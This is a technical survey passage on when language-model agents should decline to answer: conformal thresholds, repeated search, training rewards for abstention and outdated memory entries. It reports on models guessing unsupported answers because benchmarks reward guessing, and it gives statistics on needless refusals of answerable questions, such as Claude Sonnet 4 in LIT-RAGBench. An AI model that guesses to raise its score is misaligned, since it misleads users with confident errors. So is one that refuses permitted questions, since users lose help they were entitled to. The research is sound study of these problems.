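A threshold tuned on past questions comes with no guarantee for new ones, as *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) states about its own threshold. Conformal methods choose a threshold that does come with a guarantee. In the standard procedure, which *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) describes in general form, the developer scores a set of labelled examples and uses a quantile of the scores as the threshold.

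In a simple version for an agent that can decline, the developer collects 99 questions that the agent got wrong and sorts them by the agent's confidence, from lowest to highest. The 95th score becomes the threshold, and the agent answers only when its confidence is higher. If a new question that the agent would get wrong is the same sort of question as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among theirs. Only five of those positions are above the threshold, so the wrong answer has at most a 5% chance of getting through, even if the agent's confidence is not calibrated.

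But a user who receives an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the 5% guarantee doesn't limit that. Suppose the agent would get 500 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. About 25 of those wrong answers (5%) get through, and if 400 right ones do too, 5.9% of the answers given are wrong. If the entries then age until the agent would get 900 wrong, the guarantee still holds with about 45 wrong answers (5%) getting through, but perhaps only 80 right ones do, so 36% of the answers given are wrong.

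*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) offers guarantees about how often the model answers and how often its answers are right. With this method, answers were right 75.0% of the time on average across six datasets, the best result of the methods compared. For a user whose c is 3, answers with that accuracy are worth nothing on average, because the harm from the 25% that are wrong cancels the benefit of the 75% that are right.

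All these guarantees assume that the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A changing memory store violates this assumption. For example, a developer might set the threshold in April, when nearly every stored flight date is right. By June, airlines have moved some of the flights. The old entries still match users' questions as closely as before, and the reader's confidence in them hasn't dropped, so the new errors pass a threshold that worked well in April.

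Experiments with documents show the same weakness. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set thresholds using claims from a different source than the test claims, and accuracy could fall below the promised level, especially when that level was high. Some scoring methods seemed to hold up, but they kept far fewer good claims. Moon's thresholds, which carry no formal guarantee, failed in a similar way. After correction on TriviaQA, the 75% threshold let through 29% of the questions in PopQA, which cover both famous and obscure subjects, and scored worse than declining them all. After correction on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA, the threshold erred only by being too cautious.

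Even when nothing changes, the guarantee holds only on average across all questions. An agent could meet a 5% error target overall and still get most questions about travel dates wrong if those questions are rare. *ConRAD* (2026), which applies conformal methods to database queries, acknowledges this limit and requires fresh calibration for each new kind of workload.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) does this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its system keeps a weight for each possible threshold, picks a threshold at random according to those weights, and updates the weights after each rating. One rating can change the weights of many thresholds. If the user rejects an answer that scored 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 loses weight, because each would have let that answer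 through. The bound on how far the error rate can exceed the target shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions roughly halve it. This holds even if an adversary chooses the questions.

This suits a busy public service better than a personal memory. One person may ask too few questions for the bound to be informative. Somebody who asks when their flight returns has usually forgotten the date, so they may well give a wrong answer like "June 7" a thumbs-up and discover the mistake only later.

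### Searching again

An agent that shouldn't answer yet can search again instead of declining, since it may find the missing entry. Suppose its answer is 60% likely to be right and c is 3, so answering would lose 0.6 points on average. Another search takes time and money worth 0.05 points, and has a 40% chance of finding an entry that makes the answer 95% certain. An answer at 95% is worth 0.8 points, so the search is worth 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.27 points, which is better than declining. After several failed searches, the chance of finding the entry might fall to 5%. Another search would then be worth −0.01 points, so the agent should stop searching.

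*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that can search more than once. In its example, a doctor asks for a patient's discharge medications, dietary restrictions and any allergic reactions during the stay. The first search finds the medications and the diet. A component called the Sufficient Context Agent compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, and reports that allergic reactions are missing. Another component then searches for "rashes", and the system finds the information in files it had passed over.

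Naming the missing information is the useful step, because a verdict of "insufficient" alone doesn't show what to search for next. On 824 questions that mostly need several facts, the system answered 90.1% correctly even when it had to choose among four document collections. Rashtchian and Juan report an improvement of up to 34% over standard RAG on factual datasets. They don't separate the effect of the sufficiency check from that of better planning and query writing, and they don't report how often the system declines when the documents hold no answer.

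Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, propose explicit rules for when to stop searching. Their system turns each retrieved document into a short record with a relevance label and a confidence score, and it keeps the irrelevant records to help later searches avoid similar material. After each round, a model lists what is still missing or contradictory. The system answers once the evidence is sufficient and coherent. It declines if it reaches the search limit and key parts of the question are still unsupported, new results are mostly irrelevant, and the same unproductive searches keep recurring.

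These are sensible signs that more searching won't help, but the system checks them only when it reaches the search limit. It therefore runs the maximum number of searches on every unanswerable question. The published measures only compare answers with an answer key, so they don't show whether the system declines at the right times.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

Search can make a model less likely to decline to answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some left out necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

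With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, a relative gain of 24.0%. Xie and colleagues also report that the rate at which the models correctly declined unanswerable questions fell by 12.8% in relative terms. More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average. Their larger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without search.

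When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions peaked at a limit of about seven, while correct refusals kept falling and costs kept rising.

The retrieved documents seem to explain much of this. Six models declined 89 to 99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16 to 20% of the time when every one seemed to support some answer. Only 13 to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer, since people mostly write down what they know. A memory store is likely to be even more lopsided, because it records the flight a user booked but not the fact that they didn't book a hotel.

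An agent could deliberately store such facts, for example "As of May 3, the user has not booked a hotel". Xie and colleagues tried something similar by adding ten artificial documents per question stating that it had no answer. The rate of correct refusals rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search ranked these documents too low. Changing the prompt worked better. Telling the models they could decline raised the rate to 60.2%, and showing them examples raised it to 63.4%, though accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9% and 69.6% respectively.

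GPT-4o-mini also declined less readily after a run of answerable questions in a conversation, so an assistant that has just answered eight questions about a trip correctly may be least cautious on the ninth.

### What the reply should tell the user

An agent that declines still has to reply, and "I don't know" hides what its checks found. The flight booking gives some examples.

| What the checks found | A reply that matches |
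|---|---|
| No entry about a hotel | "I can't find a hotel in my notes. You may have booked one without telling me." |
| A return date but no time | "You fly back on June 7. I don't have the landing time." |
| An old entry that may have changed | "My note from April has you flying back on June 7. The airline may have moved the flight since." |
| Two entries that disagree | "I have two return dates, June 7 and June 9. The note with June 9 is newer." |

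Each reply gives the user a different next step, such as searching their email for a hotel confirmation or checking the date with the airline.

The worst mistake is to treat a missing record as proof that something didn't happen or doesn't exist. An empty search doesn't show that the user hasn't booked a hotel. The user may never have mentioned the booking, the summarising model may have dropped it, or the entry may have expired. Even "I have no record" is slightly too strong, because the agent has seen only the few entries that the search returned. "I can't find one" is safer. If a user asks whether they have any allergies, an agent that finds nothing and replies "no" could do serious harm.

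The absence of a record is sometimes good evidence that something didn't happen or isn't true. If a company enters every meeting in a shared calendar, an empty Tuesday means there are no meetings that day. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the database doesn't contain as false. It is reasonable only for a store that somebody keeps complete, and notes extracted from conversation are not kept that way.

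The agent should determine its reason for declining before the model writes the refusal, so that the model doesn't make one up. *PassiveQA* (2026), a system that can answer, ask or decline, does this with fixed rules that distinguish a topic missing from the store from one that is present without the necessary detail. A memory agent could choose the reason in the same way from the results of its own checks.

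When an agent doubts an answer, giving the reason is better than hedging vaguely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise, but the much larger gap between "maybe" and the other phrases is not. An agent that introduces an answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" has in effect declined to give it, even if the answer has a 75% chance of being right.

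People agree on the rough order of such phrases. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned probabilities to 14 expressions, and the typical probability rose with the confidence of the wording. But the order isn't enough for a user deciding whether to check with the airline. "My note from April" gives them the age of the evidence, and they can judge how often flights change.

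Many questions have several parts, and the agent can apply the threshold to each one. If the search for the patient's allergic reactions had failed, the doctor would still have wanted the medications and the diet. The agent must then state that it found nothing about allergic reactions. Leaving them out would be dangerous, because the doctor could take silence to mean that the patient has had none.

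Asking the user is often better than declining. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, counts a request for clarification as a form of abstention. Asking makes sense when the question is ambiguous, such as one about the capital of Georgia or the return date of a user with two trips planned. It also works when the user is likely to know the missing fact, such as whether the airline has sent a new itinerary. PassiveQA declines if clarification from the user could not supply the missing information. For example, a user who asks when their flight lands can't supply the landing time.

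## Why models answer without support, and how they are trained to decline

The checks described so far are used to decide whether to use a model's answer, without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to decline. How well this training works depends on why models answer without support, and part of the reason is how people score them.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that declining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the model believes about the answer. Their proof is that a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining earns 0. In the threshold rule, c is 0, so any chance of being right justifies an answer. Under this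 scoring, someone who doesn't know a stranger's birthday should name a date anyway, because it has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" can still score lower than a fair reply that contains made-up information.

Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so guessing can spread even if nobody wants it. In a later paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from their threshold test. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on the four leading models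 from that test. Each model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer selecting on accuracy alone would have rejected it.

The first stage of training also contributes, because the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage. Roughly speaking, if many facts appear only once, many others never appear at all. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but accuracy scoring discourages this. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still beats a refusal when the search finds nothing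 useful.

This argument shows that guessing improves scores under the usual rules, but not that any particular model guesses because of them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer. When the model was given retrieved documents to read on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 60.3%, and the share of questions it declined fell from 7.7% to 0.2%.

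### What an instruction to decline can do

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to decline when the passages lack the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this with GRAB-RAG, a benchmark released in August 2026. The benchmark pairs each question with different sets of five passages, so any change in the model's behaviour comes from the passages.

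| Condition | The five passages | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All contain the answer | Answer |
| Degraded | Three contain the answer, two are related but don't | Answer |
| Missing | All are related, none contains the answer | Decline |
| Misleading | One supports a wrong answer, four contain no answer | Decline |

Setiawan's software makes a passage misleading by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", it changes Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and the edited passage reads as smoothly as the original.

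Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When told to decline if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions whose answer was missing from the passages, and at most 1% of those that also had a misleading version. With a misleading passage, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and the dataset. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were right. Telling the models to first reason about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the average answer rate on misleading passages from 41.6% to 37.8%, but they also declined more questions they could have answered.

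The benchmark counts every answer based on a misleading passage as a failure, which is rather harsh. A careful person who had never heard the song would also have answered "Anne Archer", because one passage says so and the other four don't contradict it. The evidence is sufficient but false, so a model told to check for sufficiency can't be expected to reject it without information from outside the passages.

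Setiawan tried using the model's own knowledge as that source. The model answered a second time without any passages, and the system declined if the two answers differed. This cut the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also cut the rate on supportive passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. A variant that used a separate model to compare the passages with the model's own answer had answer rates of 14.0% on misleading passages and 54.7% on supportive ones. Neither check would help much with a personal memory store, because both let the answer from the passages through when the model has no confident answer of its own.

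The near-perfect results on missing answers also call for some caution, because GRAB-RAG required every reply to include a field containing either "answer" or "abstain". With that field, Qwen2.5-7B answered at most 0.6% of the questions with missing answers, even when the prompt gave no guidance about declining. In another experiment without such a field, described below, the newer Qwen3-8B answered all of them. The required field probably accounts for much of the difference, as one added line of instructions did in Moon's tests.

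### Training on matched versions of a question

Developers often train a model for retrieval by showing it questions with passages that contain the answer and rewarding it for producing that answer. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such training never includes passages without the answer, so a model that would decline on them receives the same score as one that would guess.

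Qwen3-8B, trained this way, was tested on 863 questions from four datasets. It gave the right answer 66.13% of the time when the passages supported one, and it answered 100% of the questions when they didn't. It had also answered all the unsupported questions before this training, so the training did not remove an existing habit.

Their remedy, released in September 2026, shows the model three versions of each question. Suppose a user's flight returns on June 7, a colleague's returns on June 9, and the user asks when their own flight returns.

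| Version | Retrieved entries | What the model learns to output |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The user's booking | "June 7" |
| Conflicting | Both bookings | "June 7" |
| No support | The colleague's booking | "Insufficient information." |

The middle version matters because a model could otherwise learn to decline whenever it sees a distracting entry. Training minimises the sum

$$L=\ell(g\mid C^{+})+\alpha\,\ell(g\mid C^{\pm})+\gamma\,\ell(a_0\mid C^{0})$$

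Here g is the right answer, a₀ is the fixed refusal, and C⁺, C^± and C⁰ are the supported, conflicting and no-support passages. Each ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's probability for the desired output falls. Li and colleagues set α to 1 and γ to 0.5. Setting γ to 0 removes the refusals and restores the answer-only training.

After training on about 2,100 such triplets, the model answered none of the unsupported questions, and its accuracy on supported ones was still 66.13%. Two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, also went from answering all of the unsupported questions to answering none, and their accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

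The matching was essential. When Li and colleagues dropped the supported and conflicting versions, the model declined every question. When they used documents from unrelated questions in the no-support version, it still answered 66.58% of unsupported questions, and 99.22% of those on TriviaQA, where the questions ask for single well-known facts. Instructing the original model to decline also failed on TriviaQA, where it answered 99.61%, compared with 7 to 17% on the other three datasets. It is evidently hardest to get the model to decline when it remembers an answer.

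The method works much less well when only part of the evidence is missing. When the passages included one of the documents needed for a several-step question but lacked the rest, the trained model still answered 83.07% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claim to retrieval misses, where the search finds no supporting document. The failure probably comes from the training data. The no-support version never contained a supporting document, so the model could learn to notice whether one was present without learning to judge whether it was enough. This is a serious gap for a memory store, where an entry may give the date of a flight but not its landing time. Adding versions with partial evidence to the training data seems the natural next step.

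### Separate scores for wrong answers and refusals

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Wei and colleagues' main method gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If a group contains only refusals and wrong answers, the refusals score above average. The reward that treats both as wrong gives every reply in that group −1, so the model learns nothing from it.

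With the three-way reward, declining scores above the group's average whenever wrong replies outnumber right ones. This is the threshold rule with c = 1, so the reward favours declining when an answer is less than 50% likely to be right. On CRAG with retrieved documents, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving refusals a reward of −0.5 or +0.5, which moves the ideal threshold to 25% or 75%. They conclude that 0 is best, but they measure success by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which again assumes that c is 1. The last column below applies a c of 3 to the same results.

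| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions if c = 1 | Points per 100 questions if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Only the most cautious model is worth having for a user who loses 3 points from a mistake. The reward therefore builds a particular penalty for mistakes into the model, and a developer has to choose that penalty before knowing what people will ask.

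An older approach is to label the questions a model never gets right with "I don't know" and train the model to reproduce those labels. This can make the model decline many questions it should answer. A model trained this way on CRAG declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 2.7% for the model trained with the three-way reward.

### Knowing the answer or judging the evidence

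Wei and colleagues' reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose someone asks who runs Procter & Gamble, and the retrieved passages discuss only the company's products. A model that learned the chief executive's name in training gets +1 for giving it, just as it would if the name were in a passage. This training may therefore teach a model which questions it tends to get right without teaching it to judge the evidence. Wei and colleagues describe the gain as better recognition of the model's "knowledge boundary". Training with the same reward but no documents cut wrong answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 16.3%, so some of the learning doesn't require reading evidence.

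The objection is weaker when the model couldn't already know the answer. A model can hardly answer a question about a user's flight correctly without using the entries, so rewarding correct answers to such questions also rewards using the evidence. Training on invented people and companies should have a similar effect. But developers mostly train on public facts, and it is unclear how much of the caution models learn from those carries over to stored private notes.

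Another option is to reward the judgement of the evidence directly. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, award points in stages:

- A reply in the required format earns 0.5.
- Correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient earns another 1.
- If they are sufficient, the model earns more for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer.

A model that misjudges the evidence scores at most 0.5, even if its answer is right. When the evidence is insufficient, the model may still answer from its own knowledge with a warning, but it earns no points for that answer in training. To make the insufficient examples, Zhao and colleagues replaced the supporting passages with related ones and kept the number of passages fixed, so that the model couldn't learn to identify these examples by counting passages.

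The results are mixed. The table compares each model before and after training. Before training, the model had only a prompt with examples. QASPER is a set of questions about scientific papers.

| Model and dataset | Answerable questions answered rightly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.83% → 74.25% | 42.23% → 74.90% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.53% → 91.55% | 60.78% → 66.18% |
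| Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | 70.58% → 70.08% | 30.68% → 74.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 27.36% → 88.85% | 89.22% → 44.61% |

In the last row, Llama got few answerable HotpotQA questions right before training, presumably because it declined most questions, answerable or not. Training made it far more useful, but it then answered more than half of the questions it should have declined. A user who minds errors much more than refusals could be worse off with the trained model.

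Zhao and colleagues also compared their models with search agents trained mainly on whether the final answer was right. On HotpotQA, those agents judged sufficiency correctly about 70% of the time, against 83.7% for the trained Qwen model. This supports the objection to rewarding only right answers, though the test put the agents at a disadvantage. It allowed them only one turn and counted a request to search again as a refusal, even though searching again is often sensible.

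### Testing whether the answer follows the evidence

A developer who can't retrain the model can test where a particular answer came from. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the names in the question and passages and checking whether the answer changes to match. The software consistently replaces each person, organisation, place and date with an invented one of the same type. The model answers the altered question, and the software translates any substituted name in the answer back to the original. The system does this for three altered versions and keeps the model's original answer only if at least two of the translated answers agree with it.

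For example, one question asks what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage says only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" every time it was asked, so the answer would have passed a consistency test. When the software renamed Bale "Elian Voss", the model still answered "winger". With two other invented names, it replied that there was no information, so the system declined to answer.

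Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on 200 hard unanswerable cases, which they had picked because two other methods favoured answering them. Their method declined 71% of the cases. Of the other two, checking whether repeated answers agreed declined 9% and the sufficiency rater from Joren and colleagues declined 11%, but the selection made low figures almost certain. The best method not used to pick the cases declined 31%, which is a fairer comparison.

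The stronger evidence comes from whole datasets. With GPT-5.1 as the model, Twin Worlds declined nearly as many FaithEval questions as the sufficiency rater (70.1% and 70.7%), all of which were unanswerable in this test. On MIRAGE, a collection of mostly answerable questions, Twin Worlds withheld far fewer answers, declining 0.5% of the questions compared with 49.6% for the sufficiency rater.

The method needs three extra runs of the model for each question, and it suits questions about named things better than questions about procedures or arithmetic. Like any test of grounding, it also misses false entries. If a stored return date is wrong, the software replaces it with another date, the model reports that date, and the answer passes. The method probably helps less with private notes, because the model has few memories of the user that the real names could trigger.

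### Stronger models and needless refusals

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets covering unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025) found internal signs in reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, even when the models went on to answer it. Both results fit the incentive argument, since reasoning training generally rewards reaching a checkable answer.

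The effect may be smaller when the model has documents to read and clear instructions to decline. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested models under those conditions, using questions about fictional companies and people so that the models couldn't answer from training. Of the 120 cases that called for declining, the reasoning version of a Qwen3 model handled 109 correctly and the ordinary version of the same model handled 106, so reasoning did no visible harm.

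LIT-RAGBench also measures over-abstention, using 54 answerable questions in Japanese and their English translations. Of the four models below, Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and the others from 2025. Itai and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

| Model | Answerable questions declined | Correct on cases calling for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 71.7% |
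| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining. It correctly declined in 5 more of the 120 cases that called for it than GPT-5 did, but it also needlessly declined 21 more of the 108 answerable questions. It needlessly declined 37.0% of the answerable questions in English and 14.8% of the same questions in Japanese. With only 54 answerable questions per language, small gaps between models mean little, but this gap between languages amounts to 12 questions.

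Some refusals that count as needless are sensible given the model's ability. Llama-3.1-8B often couldn't work out the answers, and declining is better than answering incorrectly. Many models also declined when a large table had been cut into pieces and shuffled, even though every piece was there. Keeping the table in order would fix that more easily than training would.

In August 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that GPT-5.1, given an ordinary prompt, declined only 5.1% of the unanswerable FaithEval questions. A prompt that encouraged declining raised this to 38.7%, so the model still answered most of them. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence, the same change of prompt made the model decline far too often, raising refusals from 32.1% to 84.3% and cutting accuracy from 62.6% to 40.0%.

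## Memories that are outdated, contradicted or used in the wrong setting

An outdated memory, such as a June 7 return date for a flight that the airline has moved to June 9, passes a test of whether there is enough information to answer, because it still answers the question in full. For the same reason, training the model that reads the memory to decline when evidence is missing doesn't help.

Reader models almost always follow outdated entries. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated facts in agent memory, the reader answered 8.8% of 468 questions correctly with no entries, and none correctly when it had only an outdated version of the fact. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models an outdated note, such as the name of the user's former airline, and had them choose among three options. The models picked the outdated option 92 to 100% of the time.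 Nothing in the prompt indicated a change, so they could hardly have done better. The harder test is whether a model notices a change when its memory contains signs of one.

### Changes that nobody announces

People rarely tell an assistant that a stored fact is out of date. They mention something new and expect the assistant to infer what has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in May, contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In each, an early remark supports a belief about the user, and a later one undermines it without contradicting it outright. The two remarks appear among up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation.

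In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change has a knock-on effect. A user who cycles to work breaks a leg, which rules out cycling for now, but never mentions the commute. Chao and colleagues put three kinds of question to each model:

- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
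- a request that assumes the old fact, such as a bike maintenance plan for someone who rides every day;
- an open request that mentions neither remark, such as a commute plan for the week.

The table gives the percentage of replies that took the change into account. Chao and colleagues later added the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 to the results page for *STALE*.

| Change and kind of question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
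|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, direct question | 92.0 | 76.0 | 50.5 | 35.0 |
| Same fact, old fact assumed | 30.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Same fact, open request | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 29.0 |
| Knock-on, direct question | 69.0 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 9.0 |
| Knock-on, old fact assumed | 14.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Knock-on, open request | 55.0 | 23.0 | 36.5 | 17.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 15.7 |

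These models had the conversation history in their prompts, so a failed search can't explain the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually tell that a fact was outdated when asked directly, but it mostly went along with requests that assumed the fact was still true. This is worrying because ordinary requests contain many assumptions. It also suggests a simple precaution, which is to have the model answer a direct question about each assumption before it responds to the request.

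Chao and colleagues also tested five memory systems. LightMem did best, at 17.8% overall. When requests assumed the old fact, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99.0% of the answers in those cases still failed. Chao and colleagues conclude that retrieving the new evidence doesn't make the system act on it. But the answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that got none of these requests right even with both remarks in its prompt, so the failure rate is probably due more to that model than to the memory system.

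LightMem's writing step gives better evidence of a fault in the system itself. When a new remark arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old entry in 60.5% of cases but judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed an update. CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues built to make this decision more carefully, scored 68.0% with the same reader.

A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, did not do clearly better. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran it on all 400 scenarios, and it scored 39.5% overall. On requests that assumed the old fact, it scored 21.5% for changes to the same fact and 12.5% for knock-on changes. These scores aren't comparable with Gemini's, however, because Sonnet 5 received only short extracts chosen by a search, and the extracts contained both remarks in just 58% of cases. Neither set of results covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

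Some of the scenarios are also open to dispute. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot, and the benchmark treats the Portland home as outdated. A holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well as a move. The best reply would ask whether the user has moved, but a reply that only asked might fail because the grader checks for awareness of the user's new situation.

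An agent's stored conclusions can become outdated when the facts behind them are corrected. Suppose an agent noted that the user could attend a meeting on June 8 because their trip ended on June 7. Correcting the return date leaves that conclusion in memory. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measures the effect with 462 questions asked after a correction. Accuracy was 90.7% with the outdated conclusion still in memory and 99.6% without it. Accuracy was 99.1% when an unrelated conclusion of the same length replaced the outdated one, so the extra text did not cause the drop.

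### When the old and new entries come back together

If the search returns both the June 7 and June 9 entries, the agent can answer correctly as long as it uses the newer one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does this, using 74 questions in October. The model received four numbered statements and an instruction that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. In one condition, the current fact came with three unrelated statements. In the other, it came with two unrelated statements and an obsolete version of the fact.

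Both models answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition. With the obsolete statement present, Qwen2.5-7B got 33 right (44.6%) and Qwen3-14B got 65 right (87.8%). In all 50 errors, the model gave the obsolete value.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because the obsolete statement was often true in the real world and the "current" one false. For example, the statements first give Japanese as the official language of Japan and later replace it with Swedish. Both models answered "Swedish" when the obsolete statement was absent, so their training alone did not make them reject the evidence, but it may have made them favor the obsolete answer once a statement agreed with it. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this. Training would not favor an outdated flight date in the same way.

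Accuracy still dropped clearly in two tests where the reader had less help from training. In *StaleBench*, the reader was right 99.1% of the time when given only the current fact, and adding one outdated version before it lowered accuracy by 14.1 percentage points. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports that accuracy on 130 questions fell from 95.4% to 84.6% when the text used the form "was A; is now B" instead of giving only the current value. The reader gave the old value 14.6% of the time, even though that wording makes clear which value is current.

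Reader models also seldom decline to answer when faced with a contradiction. Poikarayil and colleagues first tried a prompt that encouraged Qwen2.5-7B to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. The model sorted the 74 questions as follows.

| Evidence | Current value | Obsolete value | "Unknown" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact, three unrelated statements | 39 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Current fact, obsolete fact, two unrelated statements | 9 | 27 | 38 | 0 |

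The model declined nearly half of the questions when the evidence was clear, presumably because answering meant repeating absurd statements. Adding the contradiction produced 27 obsolete answers but only four more refusals. Similarly, when outdated versions were retrieved in *StaleBench*, Qwen2.5-14B gave an outdated value 64.5 percentage points more often but hedged only 1.9 points more often. An agent therefore needs a separate check for entries that give different values for the same fact.

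An agent that finds two stored values for the same fact need not decline if it can tell which is newer, since the newer one is usually right. But sometimes no single value is right, as when a user's preference keeps switching back and forth. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports that models recognised such conflicts more reliably than they expressed uncertainty or asked the question that would resolve them.

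Putting memories in the right order depends on reliable dates. Hu and Ramachandran gave models a calendar value ("Room B") and an outdated note ("Room A"). The three larger models ignored the note in its plain form. The researchers then varied its date, source, label and position. When the note's date was later than the calendar's, the two largest models followed the note 52 and 56 percentage points more often, and the two smallest 26 and 15 points more often. The note only had to be dated one day later to have this effect.

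Hu and Ramachandran treat this as misplaced trust, though following the later date was sensible given the information the models had. The practical danger is a misleading date. If an agent rewrites an April note in June and dates it June, the old fact will look newer than a correction the user made in May. The store should keep separate dates for when the agent learned a fact and when it last edited the entry.

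### When memory is worse than none

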